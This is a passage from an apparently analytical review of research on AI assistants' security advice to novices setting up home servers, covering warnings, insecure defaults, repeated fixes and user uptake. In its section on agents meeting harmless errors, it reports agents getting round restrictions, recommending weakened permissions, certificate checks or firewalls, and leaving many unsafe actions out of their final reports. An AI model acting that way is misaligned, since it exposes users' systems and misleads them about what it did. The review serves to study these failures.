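When the models did warn, they usually explained more than forum users had. In the first half, 91% to 95% of their warnings gave the cause of the problem, compared with 82% of the forum's. Llama 3 offered a fix most consistently, in 88% of its warnings in the first half and 89% in the second. All three models described a possible attack less often than a cause or a fix, although GPT-4 did so more often than the other two. A novice may need the description of an attack most, because they can't tell from "certificate checking is disabled" what could go wrong.

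### Failing to notice and failing to mention

An assistant may give no warning because it did not detect the flaw or because it answered only what was asked. To separate these causes, Sajadi and colleagues took 50 questions on which none of the models had warned, added "Address security vulnerabilities" to each, and gave them to GPT-4 again. GPT-4 then warned about 19 of the 25 flaws in one half of the questions, so it could detect most of those when asked, but it warned about only six of the 25 in the other half. When the researchers instead added CodeQL's description of each flaw, GPT-4 warned about 24 and 20 respectively.

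Firouzi and colleagues' study of configuration scripts measures only detection, because the researchers requested a security analysis in both prompts. In the general prompt, they asked the model to analyse the code "from a security perspective". In the guided prompt, they told it to identify the configuration tool, list the faults common in that tool, and check the code and its comments for them.

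| Insecure scripts in which the model found the fault | Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 snippets from Stack Overflow | General | 80% | 71% |
| 169 snippets from Stack Overflow | Guided | 88% | 78% |
| 341 files from real projects | General | 43% | 52% |
| 341 files from real projects | Guided | 90% | 67% |

The guided prompt helped GPT-4o most on the project files, but nearly all of that gain came from two kinds of fault. GPT-4o found about 80 more files containing passwords or keys, and 65 more with "suspicious comments", such as a reminder to fix something later. The prompt had told it to check comments, and a reminder by itself is of little use to an attacker. With guidance, GPT-4o got worse at spotting administrator rights granted by default, finding seven of the 19 forum examples, down from 12. That fault is much closer to mode 777, so a longer checklist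 does not necessarily help with the permissions that novices get wrong.

The models in both studies date from late 2023 to early 2025, and there seems to be no rerun of the Stack Overflow test on current ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a November 2026 study by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, is the closest newer evidence. They removed code from C and C++ projects, each time at the site of a known memory flaw, and asked agents to write the missing code. Each task had two versions that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the less secure version.

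When an agent reproduced the flaw, its final message rarely mentioned the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 11.8% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 never did. The researchers then asked three of the agents whether their code contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra named the flaw in 76% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%.

Memory flaws are a harder test than a pasted default password because they are subtle, and an agent that noticed one while working would presumably have fixed it, leaving only the ones it missed. But current models still find many more flaws when asked than they mention unprompted. When asked to explain their code, the agents attributed about three quarters of the flawed solutions to following similar code elsewhere in the project. An agent working on a novice's server might similarly copy a loose permission from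 one file to the next.

A general reminder about security still helps current models. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of working and secure solutions by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of four models, but most tasks remained insecure.

### Insecure code with a warning attached

Assistants sometimes write an insecure setting into the code and add a comment warning about it. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon CodeWhisperer, all of which were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. They found 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 programs. More than a quarter were web programs running in debug mode, which can let a visitor run code on the server. In some of these, the line that switched debug mode on ended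 with the comment "Set debug=False for production". Another program included the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The paper does not count such comments.

Firouzi and colleagues counted warnings in responses to 89 requests designed to produce insecure configuration scripts. GPT-4o's scripts were insecure without a warning in 75% of cases, insecure with a warning in 17% and secure in 7%. The figures for Gemini were 56%, 37% and 7%. Many of the requests asked for the insecure setting, so these are not rates for ordinary questions. Adding the word "secure" to the requests mostly produced more warnings. The share of insecure scripts without a warning fell to 44% for GPT-4o and 34% for Gemini, but the secure share rose only to 17% and 8%.

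A comment in the code can be enough for a developer, who finds debug mode useful while building a program and learns from the comment exactly what to change later. A novice may not realise that "production" includes a home photo server that relatives use over the internet. Once the program works, the novice has no reason to open the file again, and someone who leaves the job to an agent may never see it. Neither comment names an attack, so a grader who requires a warning to name the danger would count both programs as insecure and lacking a warning.

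Morkonda and colleagues propose reversing the default, so that the assistant leaves debug mode off and adds a comment on how to turn it on. Someone who ignores the comment is then safe, and a developer who needs debug mode can enable it. This is feasible, since none of CodeWhisperer's programs used debug mode. The approach works less well when the safe setting stops the service from doing its job. For example, if the assistant only leaves every port closed, the photo owner still doesn't know how to see the photos while travelling.

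### When the user does ask about security

Even when the user raises security, the assistant's answer can still be wrong. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, compiled 900 questions that ordinary users might ask about topics such as passwords, scams, antivirus programs and home networks, most taken from the help pages of trusted organisations. Researchers graded GPT's answers by hand over six months. They rated 73% fully accurate and 68% thorough. Only 415 (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct.

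The team graded Llama 3 and Gemini on just 172 of the questions that GPT had answered imperfectly. Both models made the same kinds of error, but the study cannot show how often they do so overall. These were the main kinds across the three models:

| Error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with something the user did not ask for | 260 | Explaining what a login app is before saying how to set it up |
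| Wrong or missing steps in menus | 169 | Sending the user to a menu item that Safari no longer has |
| Outdated password advice | 65 | Recommending regular password changes |
| Missing dangers or protections | 34 | Leaving out Wi-Fi encryption when asked how to secure smart devices |
| Overselling security products | 19 | Recommending a VPN against phishing |
| Too much trust in "https" addresses | 15 | Treating the lock icon as proof that a site is legitimate |

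GPT did worst on content when answering how-to questions, the kind a novice asks when setting something up. Its answers to these were accurate in 69% of cases and thorough in 57%, compared with 76% and 72% for factual questions. When asked how to install an internet-connected camera securely, GPT explained only the physical installation. Wrong menu steps also make a good warning less useful, because the user learns of a danger but cannot remove it.

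Current models probably do better, since the leading ones answered most security questions from real users well in Kim and colleagues' test. Better answers to security questions do not help the photo owner, though, because he or she asked about thumbnails and did not raise security.

### The cost of warning too often

An assistant could do very well on the Stack Overflow test by listing common dangers at the end of every answer, because all 300 questions contained a flaw. But people stop reading warnings they see constantly, an effect that usable security researchers call habituation.

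A test of unprompted warnings needs to include harmless questions, because false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 20 out of 100 setup questions contain a dangerous setting. An assistant that warns about 16 of them, but also about 20 of the 80 harmless questions, gives 36 warnings, and more than half are false. Firouzi and colleagues included files without faults, and their guided prompt produced few false alarms overall. The exception was administrator rights, which GPT-4o reported as a fault about 15 times in one set of project files and was right once.

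An assistant can also warn about security without answering the user's question. When Sajadi and colleagues added CodeQL's findings to 50 questions, four of GPT-4's answers discussed only security.

There is some evidence that people disregard warnings from assistants. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. Some of them used a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated method. Of those who received a notice that the suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure. They may have read the notice and misjudged it, so habituation was not necessarily the cause.

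Real conversations provide less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Sajadi and colleagues examined ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly in 2023 and found 69 in which ChatGPT was the first to mention security. Users continued discussing security in 14 of them. Some of the other users may have followed the advice without replying. Most of the mentions were too vague to act on, such as a closing reminder to keep privacy and security in mind. In one conversation, ChatGPT named a specific protection against malicious database commands, and the user asked it to rewrite the code to use it.

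Other evidence suggests that well-designed prompts and alerts work. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a study of 80 freelancers, participants wrote significantly more secure code when instructed to store passwords securely. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* reports that the code-sharing site's alerts and similar measures all improved security, but that their effects varied greatly with their design. None of these studies shows how quickly novices tire of an assistant's warnings. That would take an experiment in which the same people receive warnings over several weeks.

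Until then, it is sensible for assistants to give few warnings and make each one usable. NYU's web page *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, by researchers who worked on the 900-question study, recommends putting the safest next steps first, giving accurate instructions and fitting the advice to the user's situation. To follow this advice and include the cause, the attack and the fix that Sajadi and colleagues looked for, an assistant could answer the question about the stray characters and then add something like: "Your script also has verify=False, so it accepts any certificate. Someone on your network could pose as these websites. Delete that setting, and if you then get an error, paste it here."

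The last sentence matters because someone may have added verify=False to get rid of an error. If the error returns and the user has no other fix, the quickest way to make the script work again is to put it back.

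## What assistants advise when an error blocks the task

A user who follows an assistant's setup instructions often hits an error and reports it in the next message. In many cases, a security protection caused the error by working as intended, and the quickest way to get rid of the error is to remove the protection.

### Why removing the protection looks like a repair

Suppose the owner of the photo server wants a laptop to copy new photos to it every night, and the copy fails. The copying program may not have permission to write to the folder, a port may be closed, or the laptop may not trust the server's certificate. The error message shows which action failed, but rarely the smallest change that would allow it. To find that change, the assistant needs to know which account the program uses, which port it needs or who issued the certificate. Without this information, it can still suggest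 opening the folder to everyone, switching off the firewall or disabling the certificate check. The owner then reports that the copy works, and the conversation ends. No later error reveals the extra access, as with the upload form that worked at mode 777.

Professional administrators also make insecure changes when trying to fix access errors. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview*, cite an analysis of real access problems in which 38.1% of cases introduced a security misconfiguration. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many such mistakes to administrators resorting to trial and error because error messages contain too little information.

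Shen and colleagues describe a web server that cannot reach a file because it lacks permission on a folder higher up. People often respond by giving everyone full access to the home folder and everything in it, partly because they do not know which folder is at fault. An assistant that cannot see the machine does not know either, and one broad command covers all the possible causes.

Some administrators grant overly broad permissions so that nothing fails, intending to narrow them step by step later. *CloudFix* (2025) describes this as a common workaround in cloud accounts and calls it risky. Excess permissions don't cause errors, so administrators aren't prompted to remove them the way a refused request prompts them to add access.

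Seeing several possible repairs seems to help people avoid insecure ones. Shen and colleagues built a tool that tries out configuration changes in a copy of the system. It lists ways to let the blocked request through with as little extra access as possible, and shows what else each change would allow. They tested it on five access problems with 11 professionals and nine graduate students. The share of insecure fixes was 44% without the tool and 2% with it. A chat assistant could also offer two or three repairs and explain what access each would allow, but unlike the tool, it would usually rely on guesses about the system.

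### A rejected certificate

Suppose the laptop copies the photos with curl, a common program for transferring files, and curl rejects the server's certificate. According to curl's documentation page *TLS Certificate Verification*, curl checks that a trusted organisation has signed the certificate and that the certificate matches the server's name. Home servers often use self-signed certificates, which fail the first check. That check also fails if an impostor answers in the server's place, so the owner cannot assume the error is harmless.

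An assistant could tell the owner to add "-k" to the command, which switches the check off. The copy would work immediately, but the laptop would then send the photos, and any password in the script, to whatever machine answered at the server's address. That may never matter on a home network, but it could if the script also runs on hotel Wi-Fi. The documentation strongly recommends against this option and says never to use it in production.

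Alternatively, the assistant could tell the owner to copy the certificate from the server to the laptop and point curl to it with the "--cacert" option. curl would then accept this server and still reject an impostor. The owner should copy the file from the server's disk, because a certificate downloaded over the unchecked connection might come from an impostor.

Installing the certificate takes more steps than adding "-k", and each can fail. If the certificate was issued for the name "photos" but the script uses the server's IP address, curl reports another error. Adding "-k" would have suppressed both this error and the original one. The insecure answer therefore scores better if answers are judged only by whether the user's next message reports success.

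### Agents that ran into harmless errors

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an ordinary error blocks a harmless task, such as summarising a file in one line. The researchers ran the agents in containers and simulated seven kinds of error, with no attacker involved. They also ran the same tasks without the errors for comparison.

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The researchers sorted these behaviours into 13 categories. Most cover the agents' own actions, such as searching far beyond the task, getting round restrictions or contacting strangers. One category, "unsafe instructions to user", covers advice to weaken file permissions, certificate checks, firewalls and other protections. The researchers break this category down by error type for GPT-5, which they ran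 in four agent programs.

| Error | Runs with any unsafe behaviour, all models | GPT-5 runs with unsafe instructions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied on a file | 80.0% of 180 | 42 of 72 |
| File that only an administrator may read | 89.4% of 180 | 22 of 72 |
| File missing | 80.6% of 180 | 0 of 72 |
| Software component missing | 10.6% of 180 | 0 of 72 |
| Web page missing | 69.5% of 840 | 7 of 480 |
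| Website refuses further requests for now | 91.7% of 180 | 4 of 72 |
| Web page incomplete | 14.4% of 180 | 0 of 72 |

(The middle column leaves out a pilot of 80 runs with Claude Opus 4.8.)

The overall rate of 64.9% depends heavily on the mix of errors, because the rates for individual errors range from 10.6% to 91.7%. The right-hand column is more informative about advice. File protections caused the error in only 144 of the 912 GPT-5 runs, but those runs produced 64 of the 75 cases of unsafe instructions. We would expect this if assistants suggest removing a protection when it blocks the task. The pattern is also partly true by definition, because loosening permissions cannot restore a missing file.

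GPT-5's permission-denied rate of 42 in 72, or 58%, includes every recommendation to loosen access, whether or not the advice was bad. If a user asks for a summary of their own file and the agent cannot read it, giving only the agent's account permission to read that one file may be the right fix. The codebook, the written rules for labelling behaviours, puts this in the same category as opening the file to everyone.

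The severity rules make the problem worse. Generic advice to change permissions is rated "low" and left out of the table, while a concrete command is rated at least "medium". A careful answer with a narrow command therefore looks worse than a vague one, even though a novice given only the vague answer might well choose 777. Someone would have to separate the narrow changes from the broad ones among the 42 cases before using them to calculate a rate of insecure advice.

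The labels follow the codebook consistently. A language model applied them, and human experts who checked 260 behaviours from GPT-5 runs agreed with its category in 96.5% of cases and its severity rating in 89.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another company, checked 150 runs labelled as containing unsafe behaviour and confirmed the label in 82% of them. In 406 successful runs without errors, the labelling model found only three unsafe behaviours, two of low severity. But an agent that meets no error has no reason to give advice about permissions, so these runs cannot show whether the codebook is too strict about such advice.

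Agents mentioned only 51.1% of their medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports, and left out 41.0% of those they had carried out successfully. This matters mostly to novices who let an agent do the work, because users can see any advice they are given. These novices may learn that the task succeeded but not that a protection is now weaker.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model. In the Claude Opus 4.8 pilot, 53 of the 80 runs contained unsafe behaviour, and 32% of those behaviours went unreported. However, the pilot did not include the permission-denied error.

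### Security over repeated revisions

The simulated user in these tests made one request and never replied. A novice with a stubborn problem keeps coming back with new errors, and the assistant could suggest removing another protection each time it answers.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) tested how the security of code changes when a model revises it repeatedly. GPT-4o revised ten programs ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions, with no human intervention between rounds. The prompts asked for faster code, new features, better security or simply an improvement. The average number of vulnerabilities per version rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the late ones. New vulnerabilities appeared even when the prompt asked for better security.

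This is weak evidence about setup advice today. GPT-4o is several generations old, all 400 versions descend from the same ten programs, and programs have more places for faults as they grow. The prompts also weren't error reports. The abstract reports a 37.6% increase after five rounds, but the paper does not break that figure down.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), 43.7% of 96 series of GPT-4o revisions had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. The share was 28.6% when prompts asked the model to strengthen security. Rejecting revisions that triggered new scanner alerts did not solve the problem, because hidden losses, such as the deletion of an input check that no scanner rule covers, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Some repairs similarly silence a scanner without removing the danger.

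The share of secure results can also drop because more of the code fails to work. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, split programming tasks into three successive requests and tested 32 models. Claude Opus 4 produced correct and secure code for 51.9% of the tasks when each came as a single request, but for 40.0% on average when they were split. The share of correct but insecure code rose only from 12.7% to 13.1%, so most of the drop came from programs that no longer worked. The researchers tested the code only after the last request, and the requests added or changed features instead of reporting errors.

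#### Cloud files, graded at every round

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studies a situation closer to a novice's setup problem. Two models available in 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote Terraform files for 458 requests. Terraform's own checker and the scanner Checkov then reported errors, and the model revised the file up to five times. The researchers recorded which security checks each version passed.

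In 13.8% of the 5,968 series, a file failed a check that the version before it had passed. This figure is too high, because one check can apply to several resources. If a file declares two storage areas and only one is encrypted, the encryption check both passes and fails, so the series can be counted even if the encryption hasn't changed. Agyekum and Santos prefer to count only series in which a check goes from passing on every resource to failing on every resource. That gives 3.3%, but it misses files in which only one of two storage areas loses its encryption. The true figure is probably between the two.

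Both percentages also include many series with no revision to compare. Among revisions that the researchers could compare with the previous version, the rates were 24.8% and 5.2%.

Repairing an error seemed to carry a small extra risk. By the looser count, 28.1% of revisions that turned an invalid file into a valid one had a loss, compared with 23.3% when both versions were valid. On the strict count, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The size of the rewrite mattered more. Revisions with a loss changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 for those without. A novice might therefore do well to ask for the smallest change that fixes the error.

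Most files did not get worse overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% by the fourth revision, although files left the comparison once they passed every check. Under the looser count, 36.6% of the lost checks later passed again. But the models had instructions to follow least privilege and a list of failed checks from Checkov, neither of which a novice provides by writing "the photos still don't upload".

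*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* gave the model feedback closer to what a novice would give, returning each error from a real deployment. The share of templates that deployed rose from 24.6% on the first attempt to 74.8% within 15 attempts. Only 8.4% of the final templates to which security rules applied met all of those rules. The researchers graded security only at the end, so the result cannot show whether fixing the errors made the templates less secure.

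### A test that follows the whole conversation

No published study seems to have tested setup advice by having a user return with each new error and grading every reply. Researchers could run such a test with a disposable laptop and photo server. They would put several obstacles in the way of a nightly copy between the two machines, and each obstacle would have a known, narrow fix.

A program would play the user according to fixed rules. It starts with a function-only prompt, follows the assistant's instructions exactly, and takes the first option if there are several. If the copy still fails, it sends the new error without mentioning security. It answers questions about the machines from a prepared list of facts. It stops when the copy works or after eight rounds.

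The messages cannot be fixed in advance as the rules can, because each error depends on what the assistant recommended before. *PersonaForge* (2026) draws the same conclusion from real sessions with agents, in which users responded to files, command outputs and the assistant's earlier decisions. The assistant should also see the whole conversation, because models in the deployment study often brought back errors they had already fixed when they worked without the full history.

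After every round, the researchers save a copy of both machines and record whether the photos arrive, which protections are weaker than at the start, and whether the reply named the danger. An invented case shows why they need all the rounds:

| Round | Obstacle | Recommendation | Protections weakened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laptop does not trust the certificate | Install the server's certificate | None |
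| 2 | Certificate has a different name | Disable certificate checking | Certificate check |
| 3 | Program may not write to the folder | Set the folder to mode 777 | Certificate check and folder permissions |

The photos arrive after round 3. Testing only the first answer would make this assistant look secure, while testing only the final answer would reveal the open folder but miss the disabled check. Inspecting the machines also reveals failed fixes that nobody reversed, such as a firewall the user switched off. Researchers should report the state after each round rather than the best result so far, which can't show security getting worse. Agyekum and Santos found that earlier studies of repeated repairs to cloud files had reported only the best result.

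Longer conversations are more likely to contain insecure advice even if the assistant's behaviour never changes. If each reply has a 10% chance of recommending an insecure setting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such recommendation in five replies is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To test whether repeated failure makes the advice worse, researchers could present the same error on the same machine once as the opening question and once after three failed but harmless repairs. If the assistant recommended insecure settings more often in the second case, that would show that the failed repairs affected its advice. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses a similar control by giving simulated users the same opening question and the same saved first reply. Researchers could also compare the results with errors that don't involve a security protection, such as a full disk.

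Researchers should also record why each conversation ended. *PersonaChatBench* separates natural endings from those caused by the turn limit or a technical fault. In a setup test, a conversation that reaches the limit has not produced a secure server.

If a language model writes the user's messages, people need to read a sample of them. For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), researchers inspected 2,345 simulated messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to pass on a piece of the task did so correctly. A setup test also needs to check for messages that reveal more knowledge than a novice would have. For example, a simulated novice who asks whether it is safe to disable the certificate check has already raised the issue that the assistant is supposed to raise.

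## Whether novices follow insecure advice

Insecure advice does harm only if someone follows it, and few researchers have watched people decide whether to follow it. A simulated user can follow every instruction exactly, but a real novice may ignore a suspicious step, misread it or give up.

### A chatbot tuned to give bad advice

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a novice's setup problem. Fifteen people who knew Windows but didn't work in cybersecurity configured a Windows 10 virtual machine with a chatbot's help. They included students, a nurse, a cashier and a few software developers. The researchers said they were testing a new security chatbot, and asked participants to imagine setting up a laptop that an employer had sent them for working from home.

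Each participant had five tasks: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock. For each participant's first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a version of Llama 3.2 tuned to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version tuned to give bad advice. The order of the tasks varied, so each task was done with both versions across the study. Participants had no internet access and could not check the advice elsewhere.

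The bad advice came with false reasons. The chatbot claimed, for example, that long passwords were outdated and that a second antivirus program might catch what the first one missed. The firewall advice also suited the task, because participants had to be able to exchange text files and an old file-transfer system uses ports 20 and 21.

Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks (53%). The paper has no breakdown by concept, but its descriptions of individual participants add up to the same total:

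| Concept | Bad advice | Participants who followed it | Participants who distrusted the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | 6 of 7 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 4 of 5 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 3 of 6 | 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 2 of 6 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Disable it or choose the longest delay | 1 of 6 | 5 |

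One case in each of the first three rows is uncertain. For example, the paper in one place describes a participant as not completing the firewall task and in another describes the same participant as having opened both ports. According to its introduction, eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks. The eight and four are probably swapped, since four participants following all of it and eight following some would give 16.

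The 53% is a rough figure because there were so few participants. Its Wilson interval runs from 36% to 70%, and is probably too narrow because each participant contributed two tasks.

The differences between concepts are also uncertain, but they make sense. Anyone can imagine a stranger sitting down at an unlocked laptop, but few people know what an open port 21 allows. Lit and colleagues conclude that people can question bad advice if they have some idea of the danger to reason about, even without detailed knowledge. Passwords do not fit this explanation, since most people know that short ones are weak. The researchers suggest that participants are used to password rules that vary between services. The password also protected nothing of their own, so they had little reason to argue.

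Many of the settings in a novice's server problem are more like the port than the screen lock, in that the novice doesn't know what could go wrong. Someone who has never heard of file modes or certificates will probably follow bad advice about them more often than bad advice about a familiar setting.

### Following advice without trusting it

Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness after each task. They trusted it in 11 of the bad-advice tasks but followed its advice in 16. One person with no firewall experience opened the ports despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another disliked AI and would not trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely, but apparently opened the ports too. People may follow advice they doubt when they don't know what else to do. Asking users whether they trust an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for recording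 what they do.

Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when its directions through the Windows menus were correct, whether or not the recommended setting was safe. One participant's trust rating rose from two to three out of five after the chatbot advised disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the setting were accurate. Another lost all trust in the firewall advice after trying to apply it in the wrong program.

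Because the researchers planted the bad advice, the experiment measures how susceptible people are to it, not how often ordinary assistants give it. The study's design probably raised uptake, since the task descriptions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice and participants could not search the web. One participant explained, "I trust it because I was told to use it". On the other hand, some of the planted advice was absurd, and people may be more likely to accept an ordinary assistant's less obvious mistakes.

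The version tuned to give sound advice made a few such mistakes by accident. It suggested to some participants that they could leave the screen unlocked for 30 minutes or more for convenience. One participant thought this was risky but assumed it was the general recommendation. Another, who was told 45 minutes, found the advice "absurd" and ignored it.

### Whether training helps people notice

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a more technical group of 21 people, mostly graduate students with formal security training. The participants used ChatGPT to write two Python programs, one that stored and displayed website comments and one that encrypted text. The researchers had arranged for the code for each program to contain a vulnerability.

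Seventeen of the 21 submitted code with both vulnerabilities. Only two people reported anything odd. One submitted vulnerable code anyway, and the other submitted clean code but thought the odd text was left over from a previous participant.

Programming expertise had almost no relationship with the number of flaws missed (r = −0.14, p = 0.53). People who had more often considered that AI output might be malicious missed fewer flaws (r = −0.44, p = 0.04), but the study tested nine factors, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

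For 13 of the participants, the flaw appeared only in the code they pasted, not in the code shown in the chat window, so they could have missed it even if they read the chat carefully. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who would never use the programs. Even so, security training did little to protect people who were concentrating on getting a program to work, so novices are unlikely to find such flaws by reading the code.

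### Two early experiments

Two studies tested whether people end up less secure with an ordinary assistant than without one, which experiments with planted flaws cannot show. They reached different conclusions. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that an assistant had little effect on security.

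| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, of whom 85% were students | 58, nearly all students |
| Tasks | Five short problems in Python, JavaScript and C | 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C |
| Time | Up to two hours | Two weeks |
| Assistant | A separate window for requests | Suggestions that appeared while typing |
| Main measure | Share of answers that were insecure | Severe weaknesses per line of code |

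In Perry and colleagues' study, 33 people had an assistant and 14 did not. The assisted group gave insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them, encrypting text and adding a record to a database. In the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code that let an attacker insert database commands, compared with one of the 14 people without an assistant (7%).

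Sandoval and colleagues' study used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data ruled out a security bug rate more than 10% above that of the unassisted group. The researchers chose the 10% limit in advance, but the study is often summarised as finding at most 10% more security bugs with an assistant. The data ruled out a rate above the limit for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual threshold for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The measured rate of severe bugs per line was lower with the assistant.

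The assistant looks worse when the same bugs are counted per function or per person. In functions that compiled, the assisted group had 451 severe bugs in 204 functions, and the unassisted group had 290 in 139, so the assisted group had 6% more per function. Each group had 29 people, so the assisted group also had 56% more per person, mainly because its members completed more functions. An attacker would find more bugs in total in the assisted group's programs, even though the code was no worse per line.

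The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In C, programmers manage memory by hand, and nearly everyone makes mistakes. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, points out that a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them. Perry and colleagues also got mixed results on their C task. They found the clearest differences in tasks where a programmer could choose between a safe method and an unsafe one that also worked. Choosing between a VPN and an open port is the same kind of decision.

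Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation, since both studies relied mainly on students. Time may have mattered more, because a person with two weeks can revise a suggestion, while someone with two hours for several problems may accept the first code that runs. The assistants also differed, and both are now obsolete.

#### Counting what people accept

Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs in the assisted group's code came from. People had typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions, some of which people had edited. These shares roughly match the shares of code that came from each source.

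Twenty-four assisted participants finished with programs that contained one particular memory bug. The assistant had suggested the bug to them 230 times, and they had accepted it 53 times, or 23%. This rate understates uptake because the assistant made a new suggestion whenever someone paused, so a person could reject the bug several times and still end up with it. For a setup problem, uptake should therefore be measured as the share of people who end up with the insecure setting, rather than the share of messages they act on.

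Perry and colleagues found that, on some tasks, people without security experience copied the assistant's output more often than people with it. In the database task, the inexperienced group copied 25% of outputs, compared with 7% for the experienced group. In the message-signing task, the two groups copied about equally often.

### Confidence in insecure work

In Perry and colleagues' study, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on every task than people without it did, although their answers were usually less secure. In the encryption task, people whose answers were insecure rated their confidence that they had solved it securely at 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write safer code, but distrust may not be the cause, because people who know more about security may also be more sceptical.

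Glas, Nirschl and colleagues briefly review such risks in *Insecure by design?* (*Computers & Security*, 2026). They argue that a working result can give inexperienced users a false sense of competence, and they see uncritical use of AI-written code as a continuation of copying from forums. One of their examples is a file-upload program written by GPT-4o that works but also accepts harmful programs and allows uploads to overwrite other files. The review reports no new experiment with users.

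A newer experiment casts some doubt on whether assistants cause this overconfidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 44 professional developers did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, and another without it. None of the solutions was fully secure. Participants recognised this in only 11 cases, eight without Copilot and three with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and most participants were overconfident without Copilot too.

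### What newer comparisons found

Copilot did not significantly change how securely these developers wrote code, but it helped more of them get the harder program to work. That program had to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox, and it worked for 20 of 22 people with Copilot and 10 of 22 without. All the working programs had security flaws, so Copilot doubled the number of working, insecure programs.

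The other task was to connect securely to a server. One participant with Copilot and two without it wrote code that accepted any certificate. The researchers had already installed the server's certificate on every machine, so checking it caused no error. A novice whose home server has an untrusted certificate would get an error, and so would have more reason to disable the check.

Good advice also goes unused. One developer asked Copilot to review the Gmail program for security, and it recommended encrypting the stored login data. The developer ended the task without making the change.

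*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the newer experiments. It compared three groups, totaling 159 developers, some of them freelancers, who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The developers built a small website where users could log in and manage a list of links, and the researchers checked it for five kinds of vulnerability. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Sandoval had suggested that a web task might reverse the finding from C, but it did not in this study.

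That is fairly good evidence against a large effect on developers, but the study was too small to reliably detect an effect below medium size. The researchers also told all participants to pay attention to security, which novices rarely do on their own. They excluded 30 people who finished the task but did not keep to the assigned tools. In an older Copilot experiment that Jost and colleagues summarise, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with the assistant than without it on a harder C task, and about equally secure code on an easier one.

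Overall, the newer results do not support the general claim that assistants make developers' code less secure. They also provide little evidence about novices, because all the participants could program and none had to configure a server.

### From advice to harm

For a given setup question, the stages combine as follows:

harm rate = insecure advice rate × uptake × chance that the setting is reachable by an attacker

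Here, "harm" means an exposed system, whether or not anyone attacks it. In the invented example of 100 people whose uploads failed, the harm rate was 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05, or five exposed folders.

Each factor has to come from the people left over from the previous stage. Reachability, for instance, has to be measured among people who applied the advice. This matters because people may accept one kind of bad advice more readily than another, as they did in Lit and colleagues' experiment. In another invented example, 1,000 people ask how to see their home photo server while travelling, and 400 of them receive one of two kinds of insecure advice:

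| Insecure advice | People who receive it | People who apply it | Reachable by an attacker | Exposed servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward every port on the router | 200 | 80 (40%) | 90% | 72 |
| Set the photo folder to mode 777 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 10% | 16 |
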